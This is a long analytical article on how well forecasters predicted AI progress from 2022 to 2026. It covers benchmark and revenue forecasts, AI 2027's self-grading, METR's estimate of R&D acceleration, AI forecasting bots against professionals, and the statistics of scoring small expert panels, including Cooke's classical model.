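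LEAP's experts were closer, with a median forecast on the Millennium Prize question of 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The superforecaster Dan Mayland gave 40% for 2030. If the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the proof before the 2030 deadline, the Brier penalty will be 0.64 for a forecast of 20% and 0.36 for Mayland's.

Most of the panel had already underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath, a set of problems that have known answers but resemble ones a doctoral student might spend several days on. Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025. Even then, Todd put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027 at only 7%, partly on the view that finding new ideas might be much harder than solving difficult problems with known answers.

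A few people did predict rapid progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right about mathematics, but one success chosen after the event is weak evidence of a forecaster's general accuracy.

### Where forecasts held up, and what has yet to resolve

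Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026, and Todd finds that there hasn't been one. The median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, according to Wladawsky-Berger, while some industry leaders were predicting unemployment of 10% to 20%. It is too early to score the LEAP forecast. Some revenue forecasts may even turn out too high, including Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

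Questions that resolve early also give a biased picture, because many LEAP questions are about the highest score any AI has reached by a deadline, or whether an event has happened by then. A high score settles such a question years early, but a low score leaves it open until the deadline because a better model could still appear.

Suppose a panel gives AI a 50% chance of passing each of ten thresholds by 2030, and AI passes five of them by then. An evaluator in 2026 can score only the thresholds that AI has already passed, because AI could still pass any of the others by 2030. The panel will seem to have underestimated AI progress every time, even though its forecasts were accurate.

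This bias affects the FrontierMath forecast for 2030 and the Millennium Prize question. It also affects the tournament's Olympiad question, which asked for a year. If AI had not won gold by mid-2025, the question would still have been open and the superforecasters' 2.3% would not have counted against them. Forecasts for the end of 2025 or 2026 are better evidence because they resolve on a fixed date whether progress is fast or slow. Company revenue and LiveCodeBench Pro scores both exceeded the median forecasts for those dates, and FrontierMath scores exceeded theirs by a wide margin, so early resolution is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

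Evidence of slower progress would come mainly from questions that have not yet resolved. The next large group from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question could resolve yes at any time before the deadline, but a no, which would favor the superforecasters, cannot be confirmed until 2030.

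## Did people who expected fast progress forecast it better?

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve too slowly. As that would suggest, people who expected fast progress were generally more accurate on benchmarks. They did worse at predicting how the public and governments would react to AI, and those who expected the fastest progress did not clearly beat those who expected moderately fast progress. Much of the evidence comes from people grading their own predictions.

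### A survey of mostly bullish forecasters

The best evidence comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, which were about the end of 2025. The survey was open from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, later compared the answers with the outcomes. The organisers found most of the 421 respondents through X and AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less.

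Half of AI Digest's respondents expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected them by 2040. The AI researchers Grace's team surveyed the same winter gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2042. Three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance that the machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

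| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

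On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. On the other four benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have missed by 26 to 48 percentage points, while the median forecast missed by 1 to 20. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated them on Cybench and OSWorld.

The FrontierMath result was partly luck. In late December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low, with a median already below o3's score. The median of those made afterward was about 10 points too high. The overall median of 40% combines both groups.

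Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the outcome. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges did, which is almost perfect calibration. But only 127 to 149 people gave usable ranges for each benchmark, and they all forecast the same five outcomes. Another surprise like Cybench, where 70% of the ranges contained the outcome, would have lowered the overall figure noticeably.

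Epoch AI also split the respondents by when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. Those who said 2030 or earlier tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, but they were no more accurate. Their benchmark forecasts scored −0.014 on average, compared with 0.059 for those who gave later dates. Higher is better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 39% of the time.

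The survey included few sceptics, so this result doesn't show that they did as well as bullish forecasters. Someone who expected such machines in 2035 was in the later group but still more bullish than the typical AI researcher. A person can also expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they believe benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

FrontierMath allows a rough comparison with a less bullish group, the LEAP panelists, most of whom forecast less than Todd's 32% for the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents, forecasting at least seven months before the panel, had predicted a higher score for the end of 2025, and they were right. This is good evidence for the bullish view, but it comes from one benchmark.

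Their record on other questions was mixed. The organisers asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so that question could not be scored. The three medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as always forecasting 50%.

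That score depends heavily on the organisers' eventual decision to resolve the weapons question as a yes. After OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question to end without a clear answer. Without that question, the Brier score would have been 0.14.

The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome. The organisers supplied an outdated starting figure, but this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold.

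By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the share rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%.

### How AI 2027's authors graded it

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. In it, AI automates coding early in 2027, then takes over AI research, and by the end of the year is far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work.

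*AI 2027* included dated figures so that its authors could check the story later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers 15 of them, including benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and how much AI speeds up AI research. The authors write down a detailed path, measure how fast the world is moving along it, and adjust their remaining dates to match.

They express the result as a pace relative to the scenario, where 1 means as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, a leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so by this measure progress ran at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

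In February 2026, the authors estimated that overall progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the scenario's 85%. The authors judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, but they admitted that some of these were easy. For example, the scenario predicted that companies would train models to follow a written specification, which they were already doing when it was published.

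The 65% figure depends on how they combined the 15 predictions. They averaged within categories first, which gave results of 58% to 66%. Taking each prediction individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They rejected this method because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. That is a reasonable argument, and the method they chose gave a less flattering result.

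It was also unclear what they had predicted about time horizons, because the graph they published with the scenario contained an error. Progress in 2025 ran at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the erroneous curve, but at 104% when measured against a typical path from their model that reached the same milestone on time.

The scenario's final stage runs from January to December 2027, or 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from 32 to 49 months after publication, or about December 2027 to May 2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they estimated slightly later dates, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

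### Why a scenario is not a median forecast

AI 2027 described the path its authors considered most likely. As Todd points out, this was their mode, which came earlier than their median, so a pace below 1 doesn't necessarily mean their forecast was too fast.

The difference between the mode and the median matters because a new technology can be delayed for decades, but there is a limit to how early it can arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030, and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the cumulative chance of arrival doesn't pass 50% until 2030 (the median). If the invention arrives in 2029, it is two years later than the mode and a year earlier than the median. Someone who mistook a scenario set in 2027 for a median forecast would say the forecaster had been too optimistic,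 even though the invention arrived before the forecaster's actual median.

Eli Lifland, another AI 2027 author, had a median forecast of 2030 for an AI that could outperform the best human coders, which the scenario places in March 2027. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than its authors' earlier model had. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. At 65% of the scenario's pace, full automation of coding would still have come before either date.

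For the same reason, the story's authors cannot claim too much credit. A story without probabilities cannot have a Brier score, and a rough match with events is little evidence of whether its authors were well calibrated. Evaluators would have to judge their calibration from the probabilities they published separately.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, and put the pace at 70–90%. Part of the change may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. The first group included the miss on SWE-bench Verified, but the second had mostly been on pace, so it is hard to tell whether this raised or lowered the result.

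AI Futures Project said the biggest quantitative error in its scenario was the forecast of public concern about AI. The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group counted as a miss. The group thought the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 had held up well.

### METR's estimate and the November update

Three months later, the authors learned that they had probably underestimated how much AI is speeding up its own development, the question that mattered most to them. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, after its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff.

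METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they would not rule out a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had been improving on that index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI.

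Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Attributing 80% of the extra speed in the index to AI gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) That would put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, they had found that AI's contribution to research was further behind the scenario than anything else they had measured.

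The figure was also far outside their own forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Scored as a yes-or-no question, that forecast receives a Brier penalty of at least 0.92 and a logarithmic penalty of at least 3.2. Some of the most bullish forecasters in the world therefore made an error about as large as the superforecasters' error on the Olympiad gold question, and in the same direction.

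However, the authors chose the threshold of 1.7 after seeing the result. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect an outcome this far above the forecast about once in every 25 questions. The outcome is also an estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR's researchers analysed the data, and it falls to 1.4 when they include models from all developers. If the true figure is near the bottom of this range, the August forecast was not badly wrong.

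Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR's researchers treated this as very weak evidence, because the staff had answered informal polls with little thought and because one person's productivity differs from the speed of a whole company.

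The AI 2027 forecasters changed their forecasts a great deal. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that by the end of 2028 AI systems doing research alone would be more useful to a company than the best human researchers working without AI. In November, all of them thought that this would probably happen in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, so they can't be scored if a government or the companies do.

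Frequent revisions aren't a fault in themselves. The AI 2027 forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, as forecasts that respond to new evidence should, while the researchers' date for all tasks in Grace's surveys only moved earlier. The size of the November change is more worrying, because Lifland and colleagues name one heavily redacted report as their largest single reason for it.

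Others interpreted the evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than AI 2027 implied. This casts doubt on forecasts that extend METR's result to research as a whole, though it doesn't contradict the result itself, which concerns well-specified tasks.

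### Cotra's predictions and the "Situational Awareness" scorecards

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, came third in AI Digest's survey, but her forecasts were too high for almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. In January 2026 she published ten predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), and scored them in mid-August. She had given about an 80% chance that AI would be able to do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder tasks.

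| Area | Task at about 80% | Status in August | Task at about 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top human at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
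| Designing games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text or story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Unclear |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, but the number of successes suggests a smaller lead. Her probabilities implied five successes by the end of December, or about three by mid-August if they came at a steady rate. By then there had been two clear successes, one probable one, and the mathematics paper, which she thought AI had managed "in spirit". AI had produced proofs good enough for a top journal, but it was doubtful whether AI could write them up well enough to be published.

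AI models did much of the scoring, and their scores for the birthday party differed. Cotra also notes that she chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Her forecast may have been most accurate about the wedding, which takes months of dealing with people but has no single step that is difficult for AI.

Cotra's numerical forecasts were also too low. In January, she gave a median forecast on Planned Obsolescence of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at 50% success by the end of 2026, and by early March she considered this clearly too conservative. She had overestimated progress on most benchmarks for 2025, then underestimated progress for 2026. AI 2027 also overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and then underestimated the acceleration in 2026. A group that is right on average to expect fast progress may still overestimate or underestimate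 it in a given year.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case for rapid progress in his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". An audit after one year found that growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency had roughly matched his projections. After two years, an analyst graded eight of his main claims. Three were on track, including a huge rise in investment, which had outpaced his projections. One was wrong, two were too early to judge, and two were open, including his best-known claim, that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

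The claim the analyst marked wrong was that openly available models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead. In mid-2026, the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind. The verdict depends on how one reads the essay, because the very best models did remain private. The analyst chose the reading that Aschenbrenner's policy advice depended on, and said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months over two generations of models would reopen the question. The analyst also said that AI revenue was well behind the $100 billion a year in the essay, but this was soon out of date, because the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached that rate in July.

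Outside graders avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still have to interpret vague claims. Aschenbrenner's claim that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" is as hard to score as Demis Hassabis's remark that his company "might" soon solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

### Were the bullish forecasters right?

In October 2026, Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. He ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts. Todd had also made five LEAP forecasts himself. Three of the outcomes were within his ranges and two were well above them.

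Todd based this ranking on his judgement of selected questions and did not calculate a common score. The groups answered different questions at different times, and some of the differences are small. On time horizons for 2026, for example, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel was slightly more bullish than the median expert. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the comparison supports a position he already held.

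A larger problem is that people pay attention to forecasters who have been right, and there are many to choose from. If 50 people each had an independent 10% chance of describing the next few years correctly by luck, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them would succeed. Kokotajlo became well known partly because of an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a basically reasonable history of the following four years. People noticed that scenario because it had turned out well, so it is weak evidence of skill. *AI 2027* is a better test, because Kokotajlo already had his reputation when he published it.

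The evidence also comes from overlapping groups of people. Two of AI 2027's authors helped run AI Digest's survey, in which Cotra was a leading forecaster. AI 2027's November update was based on a report on Anthropic by METR, where Cotra works, although she did not contribute to the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this community as a small world whose premises are still hotly disputed. When several of its members agree, they may be relying on the same data and on each other's opinions.

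However, the METR result surprised many people in that community. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If METR's researchers were biased toward what they already believed, they would probably have found less acceleration.

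Self-grading seems to have biased the results less than one might fear. AI 2027 published a pace of 65% and a forecast of under 4% for something it now counts as having happened, and Cotra publicised her poor revenue forecast. But people who grade themselves also choose what to measure and when. AI 2027 changed its set of predictions between February and August, and Cotra scored hers with almost five months left. AI Digest's survey is more reliable in this respect because the organisers fixed the questions and deadlines before anyone answered, though they still had to decide what to do when OpenAI changed its ratings.

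The choice of questions probably favors bullish forecasters most. Most scored forecasts are about benchmarks because the results are easy to check, and AI has improved fastest on tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR's researchers acknowledge that their index may overstate real improvement for this reason. The same forecasters would have looked less accurate on questions about whether AI could run a wedding or manage a long research project.

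The evidence suggests that between late 2024 and late 2026, people who expected fast progress were more accurate about AI capabilities than superforecasters or the typical AI researcher. This doesn't mean that the most extreme forecast was the best, or that these people will be right about the next few years.

### Capabilities, money and public reaction

AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI revenue by almost half. In AI 2027's scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. These results don't fit the common view that bullish forecasters are right about what AI can do and wrong about how much it will matter. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of this view, that models become impressive as fast as the bullish predict but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict.

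Forecasters who expected fast progress were too high mainly on how society would respond. AI Digest's respondents, Cotra and AI 2027 all expected more public concern than polls recorded, and the predicted takeover of AI projects by China's government did not happen. Customers can start paying for a useful product within weeks, but voters and governments have many other problems to deal with. A forecaster who thinks about AI all day may overestimate how much attention other people give it.

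The measure of public concern may exaggerate this error. It comes from a Gallup poll in which Americans name the country's most important problem, so it misses people who are very worried about AI but slightly more worried about prices. AI Futures Project thinks AI has become much more prominent than the poll suggests and wonders whether it should have chosen another measure. It may be right about AI's prominence, but a forecaster who replaces a measure after a wrong forecast can explain away almost any error.

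It is too early to tell which side was more accurate on the largest economic questions. Most forecasters, including bullish ones such as Todd, expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, and they disagree mostly about 2030 and later.

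## How much can the record of a small panel show?

By mid-2025, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 38 known outcomes, and AI Digest's survey of mostly bullish forecasters covered only five benchmarks. With so few questions, luck can hide a real difference in skill or create a false one. Recruiting more forecasters helps little, because they are all scored on the same outcomes.

### Few questions, and questions that move together

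Suppose two hypothetical forecasters answer the same questions, and one ends up with a Brier score of 0.18 and the other with 0.20. The gap of 0.02 is an average. On individual questions it varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the forecaster with the worse average often does better. To check whether the gap could be luck, an evaluator calculates a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 × 0.2 / √n on either side of the observed gap, where n is the number of questions. The interval excludes zero only if this margin is smaller than 0.02, which takes about

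n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384

independent questions, or more than seven years at one question a week. Even that is optimistic. If the true gap is 0.02, the observed gap will come out smaller about half the time, so 384 questions would establish it only about half the time. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of success needs about 785. With 38 questions the margin is 0.064, about a quarter of the penalty for always saying 50%.

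Questions about AI are also far from independent, since a single good year for AI favors the more bullish forecaster on nearly every benchmark. When the score differences on every pair of questions have the same correlation ρ, n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 38 questions carry the information of 38 / 4.7, or about 8, and the margin more than doubles, to 0.14. Adding similar questions hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here. With the information of ten questions the margin is still 0.12, so nobody could ever establish a gap of 0.02 this way. Questions on other subjects or about later years are worth more, because they depend less on outcomes that the evaluator has already counted.

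Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts apply this reasoning to the recent record on AI. They would count the underestimates of 2022 to 2026 as one large miss, which even a good forecaster can expect to make occasionally. This is reasonable for forecasts made at the same time, such as the tournament's four AI questions, but less convincing for forecasts from different years. Someone forecasting in late 2025 already knew about the surprises of 2023 and 2024, so another miss in the same direction was partly new evidence.

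### Professionals against AI systems

In six seasons since 2024, Metaculus has compared a team of its professional forecasters with a team of AI forecasting systems, or bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
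| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The intervals up to spring 2026 come from Metaculus. For the summer, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, which implies the interval in the last row. Ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, but if the teams were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than nine times in ten. Metaculus would need nearly 600 times as many questions to establish a lead of that size.

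Either team could be six points ahead, so the result doesn't prove that they are equally good. Metaculus gives the same warning about the spring, when the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions but the bots often won by larger margins. Large differences do show up in samples of this size. The interval for spring 2026 doesn't overlap the one for the second quarter of 2025, so the bot team almost certainly closed much of the gap.

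Rankings of individuals are less reliable than comparisons of teams. In the spring, the best professional averaged 25.3 points and the lowest-ranked 18.6, with margins of error of about 6 and 8 points, so 99 questions were too few to clearly separate the top of a ten-person panel from the bottom. The same caution applies to the Metaculus Cup of September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) notes that the Cup has only about fifty questions and that few forecasters make the top ten in consecutive seasons.

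AI systems could still be useful for comparison with a human panel. They can answer every question on the same day as the panel, and they are harder to beat than a forecast of "no change". Developers can also run them on old questions using only the information available at the time, which produces many more scored forecasts than people could make. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported results from the institute's own common benchmark for AI systems and superforecasters.

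Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company supplies superforecasters to paying clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are specific. Some of the questions can be settled from sports databases or climate records, unlike the problems its clients bring. Models may also copy prediction market prices. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. A system that repeats the market price is a hard baseline to beat, but its score is not evidence of independent judgment.

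Matching the best AI forecaster may be too easy a test for a human panel on questions about AI progress, because both could be badly wrong. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

### Cooke's classical model

Policymakers often consult a handful of specialists about quantities that nobody will observe for decades, if ever. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the classical model, a way to test such a panel. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed it in 1988, and researchers have since used it for volcanoes, ice sheets and public health. Before the experts answer the questions of interest, they answer seed questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers, or will know them soon, but the experts don't. The analysts then give more weight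 to the experts who did well on the seed questions.

For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values if the expert is well calibrated. With ten seed questions, about one true value should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Colson and Cooke calculate that, for a well-calibrated expert, there is a 7% chance that three or more true values fall outside this range and a 0.2% chance that five or more do.

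The full calibration score uses all four bins. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula as

T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

C = 1 − F(T)

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values in bin k, and pₖ is the share that should be there. T is zero if the shares match exactly. F is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the score C is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly. Higher is better. Here are two invented experts with ten seed questions each:

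| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.31 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.014 |

An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score is

I = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / rᵢₖ)

where rᵢₖ is the share of a background range that bin k covers on question i. The background range includes every expert's percentiles and the true value, plus 10% at each end. Suppose it runs from 0 to 100 on every question. If A always answers 30, 50 and 70, A's information score is 0.55. If B always answers 40, 50 and 60, B's is 1.15.

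An expert's weight is proportional to C × I. This product is about 0.17 for A and 0.016 for B, so A gets 92% of the weight and B gets 8%. B's information score was twice A's because B gave narrower ranges, but five true values fell outside those ranges, compared with three for A, and that reduced B's calibration score to 1/22 of A's. Analysts also give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff, which they choose to give the combined forecast its best score on the seed questions.

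This method treats small samples harshly. A perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so luck alone can give one such expert several times the weight of another. Critics cited by Calleo add that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Colson and Cooke answer that, with the cutoff, the weights become proper as the number of seed questions grows, but this offers little assurance when there are only ten questions.

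### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The simplest alternative to performance weights is to give every expert the same weight. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) compared the two approaches in 49 studies, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a calibration score of at least 0.05, so performance weights had plenty of poor calibration to correct.

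They used cross-validation, calculating the weights from some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to set aside two for testing, and they averaged the results over all 45. Performance weights got a better combined score (calibration times information) in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be less than one in a million.

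The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 compared with 0.43, but wider ranges. Someone preparing for a disaster might reasonably prefer the wider ranges. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also objects that earlier comparisons judged Cooke's method by its own scoring formula, on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Cross-validation tests the weights on separate seed questions but still uses Cooke's formula.

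Cooke and colleagues also reported the error of the median forecast. Weighting the experts' full distributions by performance reduced this error by 58% compared with simply averaging their medians. Weighting the full distributions equally reduced it by 29%, so half of the improvement didn't require any information about who had performed well.

A stronger argument for performance weights is that experts differ in skill. For each of the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the panel's members 1,000 times to see how much scores would vary by luck alone. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck would produce two or three such studies. This shows that some experts were better across the questions in a study, but not that they would still be better years later.

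Knowing that experts differ is easier than knowing which ones to trust. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one cross-validation split. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which questions the split included. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general but can't confirm the weights in a particular study.

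More seed questions would make the weights steadier, but they take up the experts' time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen, a critic of the model, who suggested that it probably needs more than ten seed questions. More than half of the 49 studies had ten or fewer.

Correlated questions make the shortage worse. Calleo estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If one unexpected event moves many answers in the same direction, a well-calibrated expert can look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions can't provide more information than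 about 15 independent ones.

No published study seems to have used the classical model to weight experts' forecasts of AI progress. The closest application uses AI models as the experts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions, used a fifth of them as seed questions, and weighted each model by its average logarithmic score in the subject. The logarithmic score, a single proper scoring rule, replaces Cooke's calibration and information scores.

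The weights made little difference with three similar models. With seven models of mixed quality, they raised accuracy on the harder of two tests from 83.8% to 87.8%, but the best single model scored 88.0%. The questions already had known answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about forecasting. Metaculus's summer contest offers better evidence that selection helps when quality varies. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the top ten.

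A panel of AI forecasters could try Cooke's method, using questions that resolve within weeks as seed questions. Ten benchmark scores would be a poor choice, because one strong new model could raise them all. A mix of benchmarks, company revenue, chip production and adoption would be better, although these also tend to rise together.

### From near-term accuracy to distant outcomes

Seed questions help only if people who do well on them also do well on the questions that matter, which for AI are often about 2050 or 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a link between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

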